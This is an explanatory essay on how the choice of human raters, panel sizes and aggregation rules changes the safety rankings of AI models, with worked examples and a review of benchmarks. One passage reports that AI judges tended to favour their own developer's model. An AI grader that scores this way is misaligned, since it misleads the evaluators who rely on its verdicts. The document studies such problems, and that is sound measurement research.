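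The experiment's simulated models label existing texts, whereas a safety ranking compares people's ratings of what different models write. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting such simulations by dropping the reference set and resampling the ratings of each model's outputs.

### Why some measures need more raters per item

On DICES, mean absolute error needed fewer total ratings than accuracy but more raters per item. When raters were tracked and 30% of model B's answers were random, accuracy worked best with 40 raters on each of 125 conversations, while mean absolute error worked best with 100 raters on each of ten conversations.

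For example, suppose that 70% of people call a reply unsafe. If coin flips replace 30% of the answers, the expected share of "unsafe" answers falls to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. With 100 raters, the majority label is still "unsafe" more than 99% of the time, so accuracy can't separate the noisy model from the ideal one on this item. Accuracy separates them mainly on items where opinion is nearly even, and a test needs many items to include enough of those.

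The share of raters, by contrast, drops by 6 points even though the majority label stays the same, so almost every item provides some evidence and fewer items are needed. But detecting that drop on one item takes many raters, because the standard error of the share is about 20 points with five raters and 4.6 points with 100.

The toxicity data seem to support using few raters per item, but this may be an artefact of having only five ratings for each comment. A sample of 20 raters drawn from the same five people adds no new opinions. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity data.

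### More outputs or more ratings of each?

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 ratings has to choose between covering more items and having more raters judge each item. Korn and Welty compare this to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal, or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues simulated this choice with totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item. They fitted a probability distribution to each of five rating tasks so they could generate as many artificial items and raters as they needed. As in the later study, they compared an ideal model with a noisier copy. Besides accuracy, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between the two sets of label shares. The smallest totals of ratings that gave a significant result for three of the datasets, with 30% noise, were as follows.

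| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |

The conclusion that adding raters is often more effective than adding items holds for total variation but not for accuracy, which got worse on all three datasets as the number of raters per item grew.

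One of their simulations measured how often the better model ranked higher on the toxicity task with a fixed total of 2,500 ratings. By accuracy, it ranked higher 86% of the time with one rating for each of 2,500 comments, 70% with five ratings for each of 500, and 23% with 250 ratings for each of ten. With ten comments, many of the other cases were probably ties, since so few different scores are possible. By total variation, it ranked higher 86% of the time with one rating per comment, 77% with 25, and 87% with 250.

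The small rating totals reported for total variation may not be enough for real models. With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. Six were enough in the simulation because it added noise to every item. A real model might fail only on requests about weapons, and six conversations could easily include none. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results against newly collected ratings.

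The best number of raters per item also depends on the simulation and the statistic. For accuracy on DICES, the best number was 1 in *Forest vs Tree* but 40 in the later bootstrap study, which added noise differently. Total variation gave the lowest p-values with 80 to 140 raters per item, but its confidence intervals were narrowest with five to seven.

Homan and colleagues found that the choice of measure also mattered when ratings were numbers instead of categories. Extra raters helped more when models were compared by average error, while extra items helped more when they were compared by the number of items each model won. Suppose that model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If new raters change A's error to 0.11, the average changes but A still wins the item, so more precise ratings make little difference to the count of wins. For average error, a significant result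 required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

None of these measures is a harmfulness rate. Under the mean rule, the evaluator needs a precise average over all outputs, not a precise share for each one. According to the variance formula, a fixed number of ratings gives the most precise average when they are spread over as many outputs as possible, with one rating each, provided that the total number of raters remains large.

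That condition matters because the number of raters per output can differ from the number of people who take part. In the invented example, five raters who each judge both models' replies to 1,000 prompts make 5,000 paired judgements, and the standard error is 2.5 points. If 100 raters split the same work, with 50 prompts each, every reply still gets five ratings, but the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. Majority vote, by contrast, needs several ratings per output no matter how many people take part.

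### Why did translation rankings favour single ratings?

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends one rating per item, which seems to conflict with the advice to use more than ten. This 2024 study ranked 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, counting human reference translations as a system. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, with three translators judging every system's version of each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

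Stable ranking probability measures agreement between studies with the same design. It is the share of ordered pairs of studies in which the second study keeps the order of any two models that the first found significantly different. For example, if the first finds that A is significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the second must also rank A above B and C above D, though its own differences need not be significant.

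The result can depend on the order of the studies. If the second study finds E significantly better than F, while the first has F slightly ahead, the pair passes in one order and fails in the other, so it contributes one success out of two.

Stable ranking probability is stricter than Kendall's tau, which can be high merely because some systems are far apart and easy to order. But a study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as stable, because there is no significant result to contradict. This hardly matters for translation systems that differ greatly in quality, but a tiny study of language models with nearly equal safety scores could look stable just because it was too small to detect any differences.

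The researchers ranked translation systems by average score, which works like the mean rule. The variance formula therefore predicts their finding that rankings were more stable with single ratings of more documents. *Forest vs Tree* also found that using more items worked better when it measured accuracy. Its advice to use many raters comes mainly from measures that compare the spread of opinion on each item, and the translation ranking didn't use such measures.

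The task is also different, and trained translators looking for errors may vary less in how they compare systems than members of the public judging harm do. The translation researchers warn that their advice may not suit inexperienced raters, and they couldn't test more than three ratings per item.

Their simulated studies also drew repeatedly on the same six or seven translators. A stable ranking therefore shows that these people would probably produce the same order again, but not that other translators would. In the English–Chinese results, for example, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. The researchers acknowledge that reducing variation in a ranking could move it further from the true order.

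Their clearest finding is that stability roughly doubled in the English–German data when the same person judged every system's version of a document, compared with random assignment. With random assignment, a system can lose places because it happened to get harsh raters. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread also helped, especially when assignment was random.

### Testing many groups of raters

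Testing for reversals in many demographic groups makes false positives likely. If an evaluator runs one test in each of 30 groups at a 5% significance level, and there are no real differences, they should expect 1.5 false positives. The chance of at least one would be 79% if the tests were independent. Testing all 66 pairs of 12 models in each group would produce about 99 false positives.

Evaluators who look for a different order without a significance test will find even more false reversals. Suppose that A is 2 points safer than B in all 30 groups, and that the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points in each group, as with 20 raters and 1,000 prompts in the invented example. On average, B would appear safer in about three groups. The group with the largest reversal would attract attention, but it would also have the largest error in B's favor.

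The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 30 groups, a level of 0.05 becomes about 0.0017, so a gap must be at least 3.1 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2, to count as significant. With a standard error of 1.5 points, this raises the threshold from 2.9 points to 4.7. The correction prevents most false alarms, but it hides many real differences in small groups.

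Partial pooling, the method behind HUMAINE's hierarchical model, pulls each group's result towards the overall result according to how uncertain it is:

group estimate = overall gap + *w* × (group's gap − overall gap), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's result. The evaluator estimates τ from the data. If the groups' gaps have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and sampling error alone would produce 1.5, then τ² is about 1.8² − 1.5², so τ is about 1 point.

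Suppose A is 2 points safer than B overall, but B is 1 point safer in one group. With a standard error of 1.5, *w* is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 0.31. The group's gap differs from the overall gap by 3 points, so the method moves the group's estimate 0.31 × 3 = 0.9 points from the overall gap, and A is still an estimated 1.1 points safer in that group. If nine times as many raters reduced the standard error to 0.5 and the observed gap stayed the same, *w* would be 0.8. The reversal would then remain, with B an estimated 0.4 points safer, though that is still within the margin of error.

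Partial pooling works best when the groups' true differences are similar in size. It can hide a real reversal in a small group unlike all the others, and the only way to find out whether it has is to recruit more people from that group. The bootstrap study by Pandita and colleagues leaves for future work the question of how many raters each group needs.

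## What does a single safety score measure?

The rater pool and the aggregation rule help define what a safety score measures. The construct is the property an evaluator wants to measure, such as compliance with a company's policy or harm as the public perceives it. The estimand is the exact quantity used to represent the construct in a stated population of prompts and people, such as the average share of US adults who would object to a chatbot's reply to a medical question. Two evaluators who use different pools or rules may be estimating different quantities, so they can rank the same two models in opposite orders even if neither has made a mistake.

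*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) borrows an account of measurement from political science. Evaluators start with a broad and often contested idea, such as "safety", define it explicitly, build an instrument that applies the definition, and use the instrument to get numbers. A definition can be explicit and accurately measured but still useless, as it would be if evaluators defined an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

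Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often choose prompts and graders without first defining "safety." If raters then have to answer "Is this harmful?" without further explanation, each applies their own definition, and a different pool of raters will apply different definitions.

### What each design measures

Under a worst-group rule, a common design, the evaluator calculates a separate rate for each group of raters and reports the highest.

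| Raters and rule | What the score estimates | What can change it, apart from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained experts applying a written policy | How often outputs break that policy | A new policy |
| Representative sample, mean rule | How often people object | The population sampled |
| Representative sample, majority vote | How often most people object | The population, and the panel size if panels are small |
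| Any-rater rule | How often at least one member of a panel objects | The panel size |
| Worst-group rule | How often members of the most affected group object | The groups the evaluator distinguishes |

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 100 outputs. Ten mock a minority that makes up 10% of the population, and each draws objections from 80% of the minority and 5% of everyone else. Three others give a wrong drug dose, which only experts notice. The experts' policy forbids dangerous medical errors and the four worst mocking outputs. Nobody objects to the other 87 outputs.

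| Design | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Experts applying the policy | 7% |
| Mean rule | 1.25% |
| Majority vote of the whole population | 0% |
| Any-rater rule, five raters (expected) | 4.9% |
| Any-rater rule, 20 raters (expected) | 9.3% |
| Worst-group rule | 8% |

All six rates are correct, but they measure different things. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot follows the company's rules needs the 7% rate. An organisation that represents the minority would care more about the 8% rate, although it leaves out the wrong doses.

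The any-rater rule measures how often at least one rater objects to a model's responses, which matters if a single complaint could cause serious trouble. The result means little without the panel size.

The worst-group rule has a similar weakness, because the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high. If every group truly objects to 20% of a model's outputs and each measured rate has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest measured rate will average about 24.6% with ten groups and about 26% with 30.

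### Enforcing one policy or recording many beliefs

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for human labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters set aside their own opinions and apply one standard set out in the guidelines. A social media company needs labels of this kind to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs these labels.

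In prescriptive annotation, disagreement between raters is an error. Either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and the evaluator should correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. Descriptive annotation is meant to record disagreement, so a majority vote would discard some of the data the evaluator set out to collect.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group got detailed guidelines and was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group was asked the prescriptive question but got only a short definition.

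| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.) The short definition did not improve agreement, and the control group disagreed about mostly the same posts as the descriptive group. An evaluator who gives crowdworkers a sentence or two about harm is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, however the question is worded.

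The instructions also affect how much the aggregation rule matters. If average agreement means agreement between pairs of people, these figures imply that the less common label, presumably "hateful", made up about 20% of the descriptive group's labels and 17% of the prescriptive group's. These rates are close, but the prescriptive group was nearly unanimous on most posts, so the choice between the mean rule and majority vote would matter much less for its labels than for the descriptive group's.

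Twenty people can apply a bad policy consistently, so high agreement among raters doesn't show that the policy defines harm well. Someone also has to choose the policy, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can exclude the views of marginalised people. They consider it an advantage that written guidelines are open to criticism. Models may also rank differently under different companies' policies.

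Guidelines never cover every case, so raters must sometimes use their own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. This would help an evaluator distinguish misread guidelines from gaps in the policy. Oesterling and colleagues had to infer this distinction from the DICES raters' labels alone. The 26-point gap between experts and crowd in DICES may also combine rater error with a difference between policy compliance and public opinion.

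### When can two rates be compared?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attacker gets a model to comply, so it is a harmfulness rate measured under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing two such rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a sound estimate of its estimand.

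They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment could look better merely because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise without making them comparable.

Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their attack method and 31% for a rival. Their method effectively counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the rival had only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. The any-rater rule follows the same formula, with raters in place of responses.

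Changing the raters can break coherence in the same way. If experts judge model A against a policy and a public sample judges model B, the gap between the scores reflects both a difference between the models and a difference in what was measured.

The two sets of raters don't have to be the same people, however. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system used in Canada, where evaluators need one definition of toxic speech but different procedures for English and French. Using the same procedure also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. An intelligence test in English doesn't measure the same thing in children who don't speak English, and a panel that can't read Tamil can't fairly compare a Tamil chatbot with an English one.

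Content validity, one aspect of measurement validity, concerns whether the prompts belong in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues wrote to test compliance with AI companies' policies. Only one prompt clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so.

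Prompts that don't belong in a test can make its results depend on the raters. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts ask harmless questions about adult dating. Model A answers them all, model B refuses them all, and each gives harmful replies to five of the other 80. Experts applying a policy would give both models a harmful-reply rate of 5%. If 30% of a public sample objects to any discussion of adult dating, and everyone recognises the harmful replies, the mean rule gives A 11% and B 5%. These scores accurately measure public opinion, but as a measure of policy compliance they penalise A for answering questions that the policy allows.

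### Graders who err more on one model's style

Even with a clear definition and good prompts, a ranking can be wrong if graders make more mistakes on one model than on another. Let α be the true share of a model's outputs that are harmful. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of harmful outputs that graders flag, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless outputs that they flag by mistake. Then:

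expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each of two systems' outputs are harmful and a grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. It follows that the grader flags 76% of harmful outputs and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. Reporting only the grader's overall accuracy would hide this difference in its error rates.

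Human raters could make the same kind of error. In a hypothetical example, model A answers bluntly and model B adds warnings and polite caveats to its answers. Hurried raters flag 90% of A's harmful outputs and 5% of its harmless ones. B's caveats reassure them, so they flag only 60% of its harmful outputs and 2% of its harmless ones. Careful raters flag 95% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones from both models.

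| | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 14% | A |
| Hurried raters | 13.5% | 10.1% | B |
| Careful raters | 11.3% | 15.0% | A |

The careful raters also make mistakes, but at the same rate for both models. Equal error rates preserve the models' order as long as raters flag harmful outputs more often than harmless ones. The gap between the models is multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which here shrinks it from 4 points to 3.7.

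If an evaluator knows the raters' error rates on each model's outputs, the formula (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) recovers the true rate. For the hurried raters, it gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10% for A and 14% for B. To estimate the error rates, the evaluator needs trustworthy labels on a sample of outputs from each model.

Automated graders do show differences of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a grader built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

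*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) cut the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models noticed that information was missing. Four AI judges, one from each model's developer, scored the replies. Judges tended to favour their own company's model, even after an adjustment for general leniency, and excluding the same-company judge changed which model looked safest. The evidence is thin because four judges can be matched to four models in only 24 ways, so the test's p-value of about 0.04 was the lowest possible.

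Afrasyab, a physician at a company, also had two independent clinicians judge 50 of the replies. The first considered 52% appropriate and the second 70%, while the AI judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. The AI judges look much too lenient compared with the first clinician, but only somewhat lenient compared with the second.

These verdicts can be errors only if there is a correct answer. If the score is meant to measure compliance with a policy, careful expert review can provide one. If it is meant to measure perceived harm, a person who reads a reply properly and sincerely finds B's polite caveats reassuring hasn't made a mistake. The hurried raters' reversal would then accurately reflect how people perceive the two models.

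### Several behaviours in one score

A score can also combine prompts that test different behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the HarmBench results on the HELM Safety leaderboard. They used 81 models' responses to 398 requests and counted a response as a pass only if both AI judges gave it full marks, which is an any-rater rule. Three other tests of refusal on the leaderboard had average pass rates of 92–94%, too high to separate most of the models.

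The researchers fitted statistical models that predict each pass or failure from a language model's ability and the request's difficulty, then tested them on a held-out fifth of the responses. The best version with a single ability per language model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. With separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, this rose to about 77%. The gain is moderate, but it suggests HarmBench measures more than one ability.

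About a quarter of the benchmark's requests concern copyright. A model that fails all of these and passes everything else scores about 75%. So does a model that passes every copyright request but complies with a third of the requests about weapons, cybercrime and other harms. If new raters consider reproducing song lyrics harmless, the first model's score rises to 100% and the second's stays at about 75%.

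A benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found that the accuracy ranking from BBQ, a test meant to measure bias, was more similar to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. HUMAINE's "trust, ethics and safety" question combines several properties under one label, and most comparisons on it were ties.

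### Is harm a fact about consequences?

One objection to basing safety scores on people's opinions is that a reply is harmful if it leads to injury, loss or suffering, whatever raters think of it. On this view, changing the raters affects only how accurately harm is estimated, and if two pools of raters rank two models in opposite orders, at least one pool is wrong.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this objection. Engineers usually measure risk as the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood. Of the 210 safety benchmarks the paper reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on the share of outputs that pass or fail, and just 36 distinguished levels of severity. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

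They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a collection of real conversations, and requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. For every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the formula gives about one answered request about self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.) These figures leave out severity, and one dangerous reply about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

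Nobody acts on a reply to a test prompt, so an evaluator can't observe its consequences. Someone has to judge what the consequences would be if someone did, and who can judge best depends on the hazard.

Experts can largely settle whether technical instructions are dangerous. Whether a recipe for a toxic gas would work is a question of chemistry, and members of the public might flag an alarming recipe that could never work and pass a dull one that would. If 90% of people fail to recognise a dangerous reply, a larger or more representative sample will only estimate that 90% more precisely. Replacing chemists with the public here adds error, and if that error reverses the ranking of two models, the reversal is not evidence that the two groups of raters hold different values.

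Part of the harm of an insult is the humiliation or fear felt by the people addressed. These are consequences, so someone who defines harm by its consequences has a reason to ask the people affected. A linguist can explain the history of a slur without knowing how it feels to be called one.

Reactions are still an incomplete measure of harm. A stereotype can influence an employer who reads it even if no member of the stereotyped group sees it. An accurate health warning can distress people but still do them good. Raters in a study judge text on a screen, which may feel different from being insulted in a conversation.

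Public opinion varies more on some hazards than on others. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey by Jiang and colleagues in which opinions about sexually explicit language differed widely between eight countries, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. The raters' country would therefore affect a score for sexual content much more than one for support of mass murder.

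### When experts disagree

Expert raters don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that they describe as the usual minimum.

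The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where a mistake could be deadliest. In interviews, one said they put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. The first could give a high rating to a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line at once, the second could rate it lower, and the average would represent neither view.

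Three raters are too few to support Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that better measurement can't remove such disagreement. Correlations between raters can also be low when the replies are similar in quality, because the raters then have little variation to agree about.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with a reliability of about 0.77 among clinicians who judged chatbot conversations about suicide risk. They rated specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot confirmed that the user was at risk and guided them to human care, as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. The two reliability figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different conversations and rating scales, but the contrast fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines can produce agreement.

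A detailed rubric may produce agreement by choosing one clinical approach in advance. If it requires every chatbot to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot did so, even if they would have handled the conversation differently. Research on patients could provide better evidence than more ratings about whether asking helps people.

### Should targeted groups count for more?

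When people's reactions are part of the harm, there is a case for giving the people targeted more weight than their share of the population. Suppose that 90% of a minority and 20% of everyone else object to an insult aimed at the minority. A majority vote flags the insult only if the minority has more than about 43% of the votes, since 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.57 is about 0.5. In a representative pool, a minority that makes up 10% of the population would be outvoted on every insult like this.

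*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that evaluators can't decide whether the majority label is useful without knowing when members of the targeted group disagree with it. One reason is that those members may understand the language better than other raters. In a study the paper cites, people familiar with how a community talks made better-informed judgements of gang-related tweets than outsiders did.

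In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 social media comments to simulate the effect of giving a group more votes. In each run, they drew a team of 20 moderators and let one randomly chosen member decide whether to remove each comment. They then calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived.

When moderator teams matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users were still the least protected. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were as well protected as other users only when their group made up more than about 40% of the moderators, or about 70% when five moderators decided by majority vote. Chen and Lee had to estimate many missing judgements for the majority-vote result because few people had rated the same comments.

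Their measure counts the toxicity that moderation removes but not the harmless comments removed with it, so it can favour stricter teams. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39% of comments and women 33%, compared with 30% for men. To make a complete case for extra weight, one would also have to consider the people whose comments are removed.

Giving targeted groups' ratings more weight doesn't always raise the harmfulness rate. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, usually from three members of the group and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic. They overestimated harm most clearly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but more often missed harm in posts about Asian people.

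Some of this disagreement must be due to chance. If 30% of each group objected to any given post, the majority votes of two random panels of three would differ on 34% of posts. But chance wouldn't explain why outsiders erred mostly in one direction. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether each post would be toxic to the group it was about, so the outsiders were predicting other people's reactions and could be wrong. This supports using the group's own ratings as the standard for that question.

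Critics of giving a group's ratings extra weight can reply that the group doesn't have a single opinion. Members of a religion may disagree about whether a joke is blasphemous, and giving the most easily offended members a veto could suppress legitimate criticism of the religion. An evaluator also has to decide whose reaction counts when, for example, a post insults Muslim women. Averaging the ratings of a varied sample from the group avoids a veto by its strictest members, but the evaluator still has to decide who belongs to the group and how much weight its ratings get.

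Rating harmful text can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Muhumuza and colleagues support recruiting raters from targeted communities, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats can harm them psychologically, especially if they are poorly paid. Measuring a small group's reactions precisely requires more ratings from its members, which would increase that exposure.

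## What would a benchmark have to report to show that its ranking is stable?

A benchmark's makers can show that its ranking is stable by letting others recompute it with different raters and aggregation rules. None of the four prominent safety benchmarks compared below makes this fully possible. All four rely mainly on software to judge the outputs, and people at most help tune or check that software.

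### What four benchmarks disclose

The four benchmarks are AILuminate, HELM Safety, Scale AI's *Fortress* and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). *Fortress* tests whether models give usable help with weapons, terrorism and serious crime. The jailbreak benchmark measures how much more often models give unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain ones.

| Benchmark | Judges of the outputs | Aggregation rule | Role of people | What others can examine | Source |
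|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Several language models, identities confidential | Confidential | Three raters per sampled reply, combined by majority vote, to tune the judges | Public grades and a tenth of the practice prompts | Ghosh and colleagues |
| HELM Safety | Two named language models | Mean of the two scores, then mean over five tests | None in the scoring | Replies and each judge's ratings | Kaiyom and colleagues; Stanford AIMS |
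| Fortress | Three named language models | Majority vote on each yes/no question, then the share of "yes" answers | Experts wrote the prompts and questions | Scores with ± intervals, and 500 of the prompts | Scale AI |
| MLCommons Jailbreak | Several language models | One verdict from the group of judges; the score is the change in the unsafe rate under attack | Labels to calibrate the judges | Evidence kept for approved reviewers | Maple and colleagues |

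HELM Safety comes closest to letting outsiders test how the aggregation rule affects the ranking. With both judges' ratings of each reply, anyone can replace the mean with the stricter judge's score and see which models change rank. But both judges are language models, so the ratings don't show how any group of people would rank the models being tested.

AILuminate's human votes affect the scores earlier, through the labels that MLCommons uses to tune its judges. A reply that one of three raters called violating gets the same "nonviolating" label as a reply that nobody objected to. A different rule for combining the votes could produce different judges, so recounting the final verdicts wouldn't show the full effect of changing the rule.

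Ghosh and colleagues report an error band around each score, based on how often the judges wrongly pass or flag a reply, and warn that it can span several grades. They calculate the band by treating the human labels as correct, so it doesn't show how the scores might change if other people had labeled the replies. The paper lists clearer instructions for annotators and more human ratings per reply among the improvements needed. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) also acknowledges that a label of "violating" or "nonviolating" hides how much people would disagree, even when the hazard definitions are very specific.

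Some smaller studies disclose more about their raters. For *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test in African languages, researchers checked an automated judge against human labels in six languages. They recruited three native speakers per language through the freelancing site Upwork, paid them $0.20 per label and took a majority vote. They marked an item as ambiguous when all three raters chose different labels (refused, jailbroken or deflected), which happened for 14.4% of the Amharic items.

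*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) lists the age band and gender of all 18 of its raters and reports how much they agreed, but agreement statistics can't replace the ratings themselves. Those for Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies differ widely, and none of them shows whether Claude would keep its rank with other raters. The raters agreed 83.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, which looks mediocre, while Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance, was 0.96, which looks nearly perfect. Alpha can be low when most replies get the same rating, because raters would then often agree by chance.

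### A sensitivity analysis in five steps

To find out whether a ranking depends on the choice of raters or rule, an evaluator could do the following:

1. State the construct, the target population of raters and the main aggregation rule before collecting any ratings.
2. Publish one row per judgement, with the model, the output's number, a random identifier for the rater, and the verdict, including any "unsure".
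3. Recompute the ranking under every rule that suits the construct and for every population the ranking is supposed to serve.
4. Report each model's best and worst rank, and the group weight at which each pair of neighbours in the ranking changes places.
5. Put two models in the same tier if a defensible choice reverses them or if the gap between them is within sampling error.

The changes worth testing depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Under AILuminate's guidelines, annotators must apply the written policy regardless of their personal views. The natural test for such a benchmark is to repeat the ratings with a second team of trained annotators, since reweighting by age or ethnicity would address public opinion, which the benchmark isn't meant to measure.

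The second step doesn't require publishing any prompts or replies, because recounting votes takes only the numbers in the table. MLCommons could therefore keep its official prompts secret, though outsiders would still need the text to judge whether a dissenting vote was a mistake.

### The steps applied to three invented models

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented models with 1,000 outputs each. The evaluator wants to measure harm as adults perceive it. She has chosen the mean rule in advance and considers majority vote a reasonable alternative, but rejects the any-rater rule because its result depends on the size of the panel. Large numbers of raters from two groups judge every output and object to the following outputs.

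| Model | Number of outputs | Group 1 calls them unsafe | Group 2 calls them unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Alder | 100 | 30% | 80% |
| Birch | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Cedar | 160 | 100% | 100% |
| Cedar | 100 | 40% | 40% |

Group 2 makes up 15% of the country's adults and 30% of chatbot users. The evaluator also tries equal weights for the two groups.

| Rule | Group 2's weight | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Order, safest first |
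|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 15% | 7.75% | 8% | 20% | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Mean rule | 30% | 8.5% | 8% | 20% | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Mean rule | 50% | 9.5% | 8% | 20% | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Majority vote | 15% | 4% | 8% | 16% | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Majority vote | 30% | 4% | 8% | 16% | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Majority vote | 50% | 14% | 8% | 16% | Birch, Alder, Cedar |

Alder and Birch each rank either first or second, and Cedar is always third. Under the mean rule, Alder's rate is 7 + 5*w* percent, where *w* is group 2's weight, so Alder and Birch change places when *w* is 20%. Under majority vote, they change places when *w* is 40%, where objections to Alder's contested outputs pass half the vote.

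With these two flip weights, readers can work out how the models rank for a population the evaluator never considered. Alder is safer under both rules if group 2 makes up less than 20% of the population, and Birch is safer under both if group 2 makes up more than 40%. Between 20% and 40%, the order depends on the rule.

Cedar stays last at any weight, but the evaluator still has to check how far it is behind the others. The gap is narrowest under majority vote with equal weights, where Cedar trails Alder by 2 points. If that gap has a standard error of 0.5 points, the evaluator can report Alder and Birch as tied for first and Cedar as third. If the standard error is 1.5 points, the evaluator can't separate Cedar from Alder under that rule and weighting, and putting all three models in a single tier would be more honest.

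Tiers can be awkward when there are many models. On the Fortress leaderboard, the three lowest risk scores are 8.24 ± 1.93, 9.63 ± 2.11 and 12.40 ± 1.48. Scale AI ranks the first two models joint first and the next one third. The second model's interval overlaps with the other two, which don't overlap with each other. Any division into tiers must therefore either separate two models whose intervals overlap or group the two whose intervals don't. Overlap is only a rough test of whether two scores differ. Listing each model's range of ranks avoids the problem with tiers.

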